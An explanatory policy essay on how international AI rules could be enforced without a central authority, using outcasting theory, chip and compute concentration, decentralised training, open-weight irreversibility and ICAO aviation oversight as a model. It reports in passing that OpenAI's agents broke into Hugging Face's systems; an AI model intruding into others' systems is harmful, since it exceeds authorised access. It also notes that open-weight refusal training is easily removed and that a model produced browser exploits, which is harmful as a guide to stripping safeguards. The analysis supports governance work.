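# Enforcing international rules on AI developers and open-weight releases without a state enforcer

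## What does enforcement mean when no authority stands above the parties?

International rules on artificial intelligence are agreements, standards and laws that aim to bind AI developers in more than one country. They share a weakness with the rest of international law because no government stands above the states that write the rules and no police force enforces treaties. AI adds a further complication because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a developer may be a large company, a university group or a loose set of volunteers with no common address.

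Two AI safety agreements from the autumn of 2026 rely on voluntary compliance. On 29 September, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising "robust internal controls" and work with outside auditors. President Trump called it morally binding. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord contains no consequence for a company that ignores it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. In November, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed a non-binding declaration led by France, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere. The signatories undertook to share information and warn each other of serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau,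 who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, raised a common objection in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, saying that the declaration will not work without enforcement powers and regulators to follow up.

Enforcement means any arrangement that makes a party lose more than it gains by breaking a rule, whoever imposes the loss. A court can impose that loss, but so can a rival government, a chip supplier or a website.

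### A ruling is not the power to carry it out

Within a country, people obey court orders partly because they know what will happen if they don't. *Outcasting*, a law article by Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), calls this sequence of consequences an enforcement chain. For example, a driver who parks in front of a fire hydrant gets a ticket, and if the driver doesn't pay it, the city impounds the car. Somewhere along the chain, an official may use force. Without that official, the order would still be valid, but no one would impound the car.

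Treaties usually have no official who can force the parties to comply. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a compulsory procedure for settling trade disputes, and its panels can find that a state has broken the rules. But the WTO can only permit the injured state to retaliate with its own trade measures, up to an approved amount. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin concluded that international law was not properly law because no sovereign enforced it. For AI, that classification matters less than the lack of enforcement. An international tribunal could rule that a laboratory must not release a model, and the laboratory could still release it the same day unless someone with power over the laboratory chose to act.

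No world enforcer is coming. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told the November 2026 APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The US-China understanding in the article's title, that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

### Who does the enforcing

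Talk of "enforcing AI rules internationally" runs together three rather different situations.

States can agree on a rule and each enforce it at home. In civil aviation, for example, a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the standards, and national regulators enforce them by grounding aircraft.

A state can also act alone, without a treaty, by using something it controls to influence conduct in other countries. The main example in AI is export controls, which require a government's permission before listed goods, software or technology go abroad. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of governance proposals, groups them with the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union rules spill over into other jurisdictions. A foreign company that wants to keep selling in Europe may find it easiest to follow the European rule everywhere.

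Private parties can also enforce a rule with no state behind them. Hathaway and Shapiro's two main historical examples are medieval Iceland and the law of the medieval Catholic Church. Iceland had courts and a legislature but no police, public prosecutors or prisons, so a victim had to bring the case himself. A defendant who lost and did not pay a three-mark fine faced three years' banishment. If he did not leave, he became a full outlaw. His neighbours could not shelter him, and anyone could kill him with impunity. The killing makes Iceland a poor model for most purposes, but much of the penalty's force came from exclusion, since people struggled to survive there alone. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied gentler versions in communities that police their own fisheries and pastures. In AI, cloud providers and the sites that host models are among the private parties that could refuse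 service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts both among the actors placed to manage risks.

Aviation rules and export controls therefore depend on state enforcement, by national officials who can fine, seize and prosecute. No enforcer stands above those officials. If a government will not apply an aviation standard to its own airlines, nobody else can do so. The aviation example does not show that AI rules could do without state power.

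### Outcasting

Hathaway and Shapiro reply to Austin that he and his successors treated the modern state as the only model of law enforcement. They describe an alternative called outcasting, which means "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership" without using force. The body that makes a rule need not do the excluding itself, and in international law it usually leaves that to states.

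The international postal system is a simple example of enforcement without a higher authority. Under an 1874 treaty, the members of what is now the Universal Postal Union deliver one another's letters at more or less uniform rates and treat foreign mail like their own. If a country blocked mail passing through to somewhere else, the postal convention of 1947 allowed other postal administrations to stop exchanging mail with it after giving notice by telegraph. The country's own citizens then lost their mail service with the countries that stopped. This required no inspector and no action by the Union's staff.

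If one postal service refuses another's mail, the other can refuse its mail in return. Responding in kind often makes no sense, however. No state would punish another for making too many ozone-destroying chemicals by making more itself, so the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on those chemicals, allows its members to suspend the offender's right to trade in them. AI rules would also need a different kind of penalty, since it would make no sense to answer one reckless release with another. Refusing the offender chips, computing or customers might work.

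How much force outcasting needs in reserve depends on whether the excluded party has to cooperate. A boycott needs only the cooperation of the boycotters. Under the treaty on pollution from ships, by contrast, a port can forbid a substandard tanker to sail, but the crew could still sail unless somebody physically stopped them. Likewise, a chipmaker can refuse to sell AI chips without the buyer's cooperation, but an order not to publish a model works only if the developer obeys it or someone can make it obey.

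*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro’s Outcasting* (2011), a reply on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, asks whether the theory is limited by its assumption that state sovereignty remains the foundation of international law. That is a fair worry for AI, since Hathaway and Shapiro's international cases mostly concern states, and AI developers are mostly companies. The logic of exclusion still applies reasonably well to private parties, since the Icelandic outlaw was one. Membership is a harder problem, because a group can expel a member but can only refuse a developer that never joined the things it asks the group for.

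### When exclusion deters

Hathaway and Shapiro give no formula, but the basic condition is short. A breaker gains *g* once by breaking the rule. Others catch it with probability *p*, and it then loses benefits worth *L* in total. Its expected loss is *p* times *L*, so the rule holds only if

*pL* > *g*

The size of *L* depends on how long the exclusion lasts and how much the breaker cares about the future. Write *b* for the benefit that the breaker draws from the group in each period, say a year. Write *d* for its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1: the breaker values a benefit that arrives one period later at *d* times its face value. Permanent exclusion that starts in the next period costs *bd* + *bd*² + *bd*³ and so on, which adds up to

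*L* = *b* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If *g* = 10, *b* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, then *L* = 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16, and the rule holds only if 16*p* exceeds 10, which requires *p* to exceed 0.625. The others must therefore catch more than five breaches in eight, which is hard for many kinds of misconduct. Hathaway and Shapiro mention oil spilt at sea, where the difficulty of tracing a slick to a ship hampered the rules for years.

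Small changes to the numbers can make the rule fail. If the group suspends the breaker for four periods instead of permanently, *L* falls to about 9.4, and the rule fails even when the group catches every breach. A fifth period raises *L* to about 10.8, which is just enough if detection is certain. Impatience weakens the rule even more. With *d* = 0.5, the breaker loses only 4 from permanent exclusion, well short of the 10 it gains. A laboratory that believes the next few months will settle the competition is in roughly that position, and its *g* is probably large as well.

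If the breaker needs nothing from the group, *b* = 0. Then *L* = 0 and *pL* = 0 at every value of *p*, so no amount of detection makes the rule hold. Hathaway and Shapiro's nearest real case is Burma in 2011, which sanctions and its own choices had isolated so far that other countries had little left to take away. A breaker that is not isolated can also have a *b* near zero, because *b* counts only what it cannot get elsewhere. If a second supplier sells the same thing at a slightly higher price, *b* shrinks to the difference in price.

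The condition assumes that people keep rules only because they fear exclusion. Real people also keep rules because they think them right or would be ashamed to break them, and Icelanders paid their fines partly for such reasons. So a rule can survive somewhat worse numbers than these. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that somebody will do the excluding, because excluding a valuable partner hurts those who do it. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. By 2011 it had suspended none. The award was a fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and the United States supplied 58.2 per cent of its imports in 2007. Hathaway and Shapiro make the general point that the more a member contributes to a group, the harder the others find it to throw that member out.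 This matters in AI, where a handful of countries and companies supply most of what everyone else uses.

### Four questions for any arrangement

The condition turns into four questions that one can put to a treaty, an export control, a club of developers or a hosting site's terms of use:

1. Who detects a breach?
2. Who decides that it was one?
3. What do the others then withhold?
4. Does the breaker need it?

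Detection largely determines *p*. Deciding whether a party broke the rules also matters, because excluding it on a mere accusation can destroy the cooperation that exclusion is meant to protect. Hathaway and Shapiro think this is why most modern regimes require a ruling before anyone retaliates. Slow or divided deciders also lower *p*, and people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous will be both slow and divided. The last two questions determine *L*, and the fourth is the easiest to overlook in proposals for AI rules.

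The White House accord does badly on this test. Outside auditors might detect a breach, but the companies define the scope of the oversight, and nobody has committed to withholding anything, so the fourth question does not arise. Companies may still keep their word, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The report also notes that no standardised external audits exist for the safety frameworks these companies publish.

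### Open models, closed models and three test cases

The answers depend heavily on how a developer distributes its model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can cut off any of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, though the training data and code may stay private. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight models, notes that the developer cannot recall the copies after publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

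Three test cases cover most of the range. The first is the closed laboratory, a company such as Anthropic that sells access to a model but keeps the weights. It relies on offices, bank accounts, paying customers and a continuing supply of computing, so many others can withhold something it needs. It can also withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The open-weight laboratory is a large company that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do in China and Mistral does in France. It too has premises and suppliers, and it will want chips for its next model. But a penalty that arrives after publication can only make the company regret the release. To prevent one, the threat has to be credible beforehand. (A single company can fall under both headings: by mid-2025 OpenAI, long a closed developer, had announced plans for an open-weight model.)

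The scattered group consists of contributors in many countries with no central company. They may modify someone else's published weights or try to train a model together on computers in different places. The group has no head office to fine, and often no single person whose compliance would be enough. Such a group might come close to *b* = 0. But it might also depend on rented computing, a website to distribute its files and a laboratory's published weights to start from, and the providers of these could refuse to supply them.

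## How decentralised is AI development, and what can be controlled after weights are published?

A model goes through up to six stages. Companies make chips, and a developer uses them to train the model, then decides whether to publish the weights. If it does, websites host the files, other people modify them, and users run the resulting models. A stage is a point of control if someone there can withhold something the developer or user needs, and this works best when few parties supply it.

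| Stage | Who could refuse | What they could refuse | How many such parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers, factories and their equipment suppliers | AI chips, or the means to make them | A handful, and only one at some steps |
| Training | Cloud providers and data-centre owners | Large blocks of computing time | Few for the largest runs, many for small ones |
| Publication | The developer | The weights | One for each model |
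| Hosting | Model-sharing sites | Storage and downloads | One dominant site, with several substitutes |
| Modification | Sellers of computing | Computing time, in modest amounts | Very many, and none if the user owns the hardware |
| Use, closed model | The developer and its partners | Access | One or a few |
| Use, open-weight model | Sellers of computing | Hardware to run a copy | Very many, and none if the user owns the hardware |

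### Chips and training

The chip stage has the fewest suppliers. Large models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China's Huawei designs its own accelerators, which can meet at least part of Chinese developers' needs, but most countries have no such alternative. The National Law Review concluded in July 2026 that every credible national AI programme outside the two leading powers still depends on Nvidia hardware. Governments can use this dependence through export controls on chips.

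According to the same article, the United States and China together hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI development. That figure measures concentration by country. Many firms within the two countries rent out computing power, but a calculation shows that few of them could supply enough for a frontier training run.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. Suppose a developer wants to spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a model, and each of its chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 10,000 chips, the run takes

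10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

Training a model at this scale on 1,000 chips takes about eight years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips in constant use for months, so it must either own a very large data centre or rent from someone who does.

The best open-weight models may need much less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot AI of Beijing used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. On the same assumptions, 1,000 chips could complete that training run in under six months. Epoch's estimate for xAI's closed Grok 4 is nearly ninety times as high, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch labels it speculative. If the Kimi K2.5 estimate is even roughly right, a rule that applied only to training runs above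 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered the model, which was far below that threshold.

### Training over ordinary internet links

The scattered group has no data centre, but it could pool computers in many places. This is called decentralised training, and the main obstacle is communication. In a data centre, each chip works on its own slice of the data, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the others before any of them takes the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each, one exchange means sending 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A training step may last only a few seconds, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

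Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round this in 2023, under the name DiLoCo, and many later projects use some version of it. It works by letting the participants talk much less often:

1. Every participant starts from the same copy of the weights.
2. Each one trains alone on its own share of the data, perhaps for 100 or 500 steps, and sends nothing.
3. Each one works out how far its weights have moved, and sends that difference to the others, often in compressed form.
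4. The group averages the differences and applies the average to the shared copy. Everyone starts again from there.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the 160 seconds of waiting average about a third of a second per step. However, participants' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which may waste some computing, and in the basic version each participant needs enough memory to train the whole model.

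A group that admits strangers also has to check what they send. A contributor might submit bad updates, either to damage the model or to collect a reward without doing the work. Other participants can test whether an update improves the model's predictions on data they have set aside, or they can repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. They reject updates that fail and can exclude anyone who keeps sending them. This is outcasting on a small scale, and it seems to work tolerably well, but it only checks the quality of contributions, so it doesn't stop a group from competently training a dangerous model.

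The decentralised training runs completed so far are small by frontier standards. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty contributors supplied computing from three continents, but the run never used more than 14 servers at once, each with eight data-centre chips. A project on the Bittensor cryptocurrency network announced a larger model, Covenant-72B, in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Nous Research, another American start-up, set out in 2025 to train a 40-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens, a target that would require ten times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

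Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much computing almost three years later. That is about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. But from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the computing used rose about eightfold in 16 months. At that pace, decentralised runs would reach Grok 4's level in about four and a half years, though the frontier would have advanced by then. This projection is weak because it rests on only two runs, and somebody may already have finished a larger one.

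Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 in November 2025 by taking weights that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had already published and training them further on an ordinary cluster of 512 chips. For a group without much money, downloading a strong model is far easier than training one from scratch.

### Publication cannot be undone

Anyone who wants to restrict an open-weight model has to deal with one company before the weights are published and with everyone who holds a copy afterwards. The copies are identical to the original and work without any contact with the developer. If the developer deletes its files, new users have to find the weights elsewhere, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on.

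Once a model's weights are published, users need little from its developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, evaluated Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 a few weeks after its release in June 2026. According to the agency's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They did not use Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not refuse them access or see what they asked the model.

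A government can still restrict access to a closed model after its release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review reports that most of the world lost access. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. A similar letter to Z.ai could not have cut off access to GLM-5.2, because its weights were already public.

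Publication also removes most of the safeguards. A closed developer can monitor requests, run separate filters on them and ban users, but none of these controls come with a download. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does, but it is stored in the weights, which anyone who has them can change. In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judges refusal training to be "often easily reversible" for this reason. *Beyond the binary* cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

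Some published models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

Many users want a model that no one else can switch off, because they can keep their data private and no foreign government can cut them off. Openness can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as attackers do. They disagree about whether a given release does more good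 than harm, but neither claims that anyone could take the weights back.

### Hosting, modification and use

Most people get open weights from Hugging Face because using one site is convenient. In 2025 it held more than 200,000 text-generation models. Fewer people would find a model if Hugging Face refused to host it. But a determined group could still upload the model to a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, put the files on a private server, or share them directly between users.

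Adoption figures show that a few model families have very many derivatives. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and that roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. It also reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Meta claimed a billion downloads for its Llama family in March 2025. None of these figures measures the number of users. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and one download can serve a whole company. The National Law Review also took its figures from other sources.

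*The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) reports a large quantitative study of Hugging Face, which found that both development and adoption were very uneven. National projects rely on the same few model families. The UAE's K2 Think started from Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the coding company Cursor built its own model on Chinese open weights. The number of models on Hugging Face therefore greatly overstates the number of organisations that can make a strong one from scratch.

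Modifying a model usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it. The developer's licence may set limits, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Companies that rent out computing are among those who could still refuse to help, but there are many such companies.

Running a very large model does take serious hardware. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A user can save memory by storing each one less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up

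2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights just fit on ten of them, with about 10 gigabytes left for everything else. A model needs more working memory as the text it handles gets longer, so two standard servers with eight accelerators each would be more practical. Few individuals own this much hardware, but a small company or a university department can rent it by the hour. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, while running a copy takes perhaps sixteen for as long as it is in use.

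Smaller models lower the hardware requirement further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. A private individual could then run a model with last year's best capabilities at home, where nobody could refuse them access.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

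Measurements from 2026 put published models about three to eight months behind closed ones. The points above would matter less if the gap were years, because a rule that bound only closed laboratories would then keep the most dangerous capabilities under control for years.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of the statistical re-runs. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to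 October 2025, was three months.

In July 2026, AISI measured hacking ability alone and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

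Kimi K3 narrowed the gap within weeks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

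CAISI has published the longest estimate of the lag. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to jointly estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. In spring 2026 it used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains and put it about eight months behind. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older, and similar in hacking to one about four months older. The Decoder is sceptical of CAISI's claim that Chinese models are falling further behind. It suspects the agency of having a political agenda and points to an independent index by Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

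The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed the closed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public software benchmark but by 19 on CAISI's private one. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting may lower the models' scores.

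The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is also the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Half a year seems a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the closed models that outsiders can test. Laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, and the lag behind those is longer. Open-weight models can be dangerous even with a half-year lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

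A rule that stopped only the closed laboratories would therefore gain about six months. The gain might be somewhat larger if open-weight developers learn from closed models and would slow down without them. Even so, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web.

### Concentrated before publication, dispersed after it

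Control over chips, frontier-scale training and the decision to publish weights is concentrated. Once the weights are published, modification and use are dispersed, and hosting is somewhere in between.

For the closed laboratory, every stage stays concentrated. The open-weight laboratory is just as exposed until the day it publishes.

The scattered group is the hardest to reach directly, because many of its members can run or alter the models they have without anyone's permission. But it cannot yet train anything close to the frontier by itself, and its best models start from weights that a well-funded company chose to publish. A rule that bound those companies would therefore also limit the scattered group, without anyone having to find its members. That would last until decentralised training caught up or somebody stole or leaked a closed model's weights.

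## Why do states and airlines obey international aviation rules?

Governments follow international aviation safety standards largely because their airlines could otherwise lose foreign routes. ICAO, the UN agency that sets the standards, cannot ground aircraft. But an airline that sells international flights has to land in other countries, and the governments there can refuse to let it land.

### The terms of access

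The system rests on the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which most people call the Chicago Convention after the city where states signed it. Each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, no airline may run a scheduled international service into or over that territory without the state's permission. Other articles set the terms on which states let one another's aircraft in:

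1. ICAO's Council, a body of 36 states that the full membership elects, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote (Articles 37 and 90). The standard normally takes effect within three months, unless a majority of all member states object.
2. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells every other state (Article 38).
3. States must accept one another's certificates for aircraft and crew, provided that the requirements behind those certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards (Article 33).
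4. If the papers of an aircraft or crew member record a shortfall, they may fly abroad only with the permission of each state they enter (Article 40).

Article 38 lets states deviate from the standards. Australia publishes a list of its deviations, Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), and its airlines still fly abroad. But Article 33 limits how far a state can go. If its requirements fall below the minimum, other states no longer have to accept its certificates and can turn its aircraft away without breaking the treaty.

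Airlines obey these rules mostly because their own government certifies their aircraft, licenses their crews and can withdraw both permissions. Article 12 also requires that government to make sure its aircraft obey local traffic rules wherever they fly. Article 16 lets foreign officials search an aircraft when it lands and inspect its documents.

The Convention also contains formal penalties, which states have hardly ever used. If states can't settle a disagreement about the treaty by negotiation, any of them may take it to the Council for a decision, and the loser can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or an international court (Articles 84 and 85). If an airline defies a final decision, every member state must close its airspace to that airline (Article 87), so here too enforcement depends on member states excluding the airline. A state in default loses its votes in ICAO (Article 88).

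The Council did not rule on the merits of any such dispute until May 2025, 80 years after the signing. It then found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations when Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, and under Article 86 the appeal suspends the Council's decision.

### Audits, ratings and bans

Governments rely on published judgements about one another's regulators. ICAO has audited its members since 1999. According to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, auditors work through a standard set of 790 questions, leave out those that don't apply to the country, and mark the rest satisfactory or not. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory.

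ICAO publishes the most serious failures as "significant safety concerns" and marks them on its website with a red flag beside the country's name. According to a note in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a flag means that the state is not supervising its airlines and aircraft properly, not necessarily that any particular one is unsafe. ICAO shares the finding with all its members, and each decides how to respond.

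The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether a country's regulator meets ICAO standards. The country is rated Category 1 if its regulator meets them and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from Category 2 countries cannot launch or expand services to the United States, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The restriction also covers code-sharing, in which an airline sells seats on a partner's flights.

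The European Union goes further and bans airlines. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) counts 154 airlines on the EU list in June 2026. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission judged inadequate, 22 were Russian, and the remaining six had serious safety deficiencies of their own. According to the trade publication ch-aviation, a listed airline cannot fly to, from or over the EU. The Commission decides which airlines to list on the advice of a committee that normally meets two or three times a year, and it has a faster procedure for emergencies.

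Passengers may add to the penalty by avoiding listed airlines. In a survey accompanying the European Commission's June update, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 per cent check the list before they fly, so the effect on bookings is probably smaller than this suggests.

This is outcasting by states that act separately, and they can disagree. In 2015, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating while the EU left Thai airlines off its list of banned airlines. Exclusion also does fairly little harm to the state that imposes it. Antigua would have hurt itself by retaliating against the United States over gambling, but a government that bars a foreign airline mostly shifts passengers to other airlines, including some from its own country. That makes enforcement more likely, though it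 also gives governments a motive to abuse exclusion. The FAA has downgraded important partners, including India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand had held the FAA's top rating since 1997, according to *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025), a report from the aviation research firm CAPA. ICAO inspected the country in January 2015. On 18 June it put a red flag beside Thailand's name, with 33 significant safety concerns, mainly about how the regulator certified airlines. Thailand scored below the global average in all eight areas that ICAO audits, according to Creedy's *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"* (2017).

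The FAA lowered Thailand to Category 2 later that year, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Reuters attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods. The red flag also seriously held back newer Thai airlines that wanted to expand in Japan and South Korea, according to a market observer in the Bangkok Post's *Prayut: Aviation red flag removed, airline shares jump*. ICAO had audited the regulator, not the airlines, so well-run airlines lost business because a government office was weak. That looks unfair, but it gave them a good reason to press for reform.

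In response to the red flag, the government split its aviation department into three bodies, including a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). CAAT introduced a new certification system and made every airline with international flights apply again. From April 2016, experts from the consulting arm of Britain's aviation regulator helped CAAT recertify 20 airlines, according to AviationPros.

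ICAO's auditors returned from 20 to 27 September 2017 to check the work. A committee in Montreal removed the red flag on 6 October, as CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* records. The flag had lasted almost 28 months. ICAO had required Thailand to fix the dangerous problems, but most of the lesser ones were still open, and the number of audit findings against it had fallen from 572 to 463.

The American restriction lasted much longer. The FAA began a full reassessment in November 2024 and found 36 problems. During the FAA's final visit, from 10 to 12 March 2025, it and CAAT signed a record confirming that Thailand had resolved them all. Thailand announced its return to Category 1 on 22 April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had removed its flag.

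Thai airlines could still fly abroad, but they lost mostly the chance to grow while tourism to Thailand was rising fast. That was apparently enough to make the government rebuild its regulator. Kyrgyzstan took far longer under a harsher penalty. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026, after the Kyrgyz regulator had suspended the certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven with active certificates.

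### Compliance and safety

The average state passes about seven in ten of ICAO's questions. ICAO put the worldwide average at 69 per cent for 2025. Six members, including Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit by the end of 2024. Across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison, the average rose by about six percentage points between 2014 and 2024, but progress was uneven:

| What auditors check | Average score in 2014 (%) | Average score in 2024 (%) |
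|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| The regulator's organisation and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Fixing known safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States have become much better at writing rules and hiring staff, but only slightly better at making airlines fix the problems inspectors find. The top five rows, which measure whether a state has set up a proper regulator, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the bottom three, which measure whether the regulator does its job, rose by 3.7.

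The scores can also be old. *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's audit programme, reports 20 audit activities in 2025 and seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would reach each of its 193 members about once every ten years, and some of the activities are only follow-up checks. Auditors identified 2,862 problems during the year and closed 985. The programme's current head wants to explore time limits on results.

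It is harder to establish whether the audits make flying safer. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999, before the audits began, had applied to later traffic. The actual number was well below the projection. But the comparison has no control group, and aircraft technology improved over the same period, as ICAO acknowledges. So the audits may have helped, but how much is unknown.

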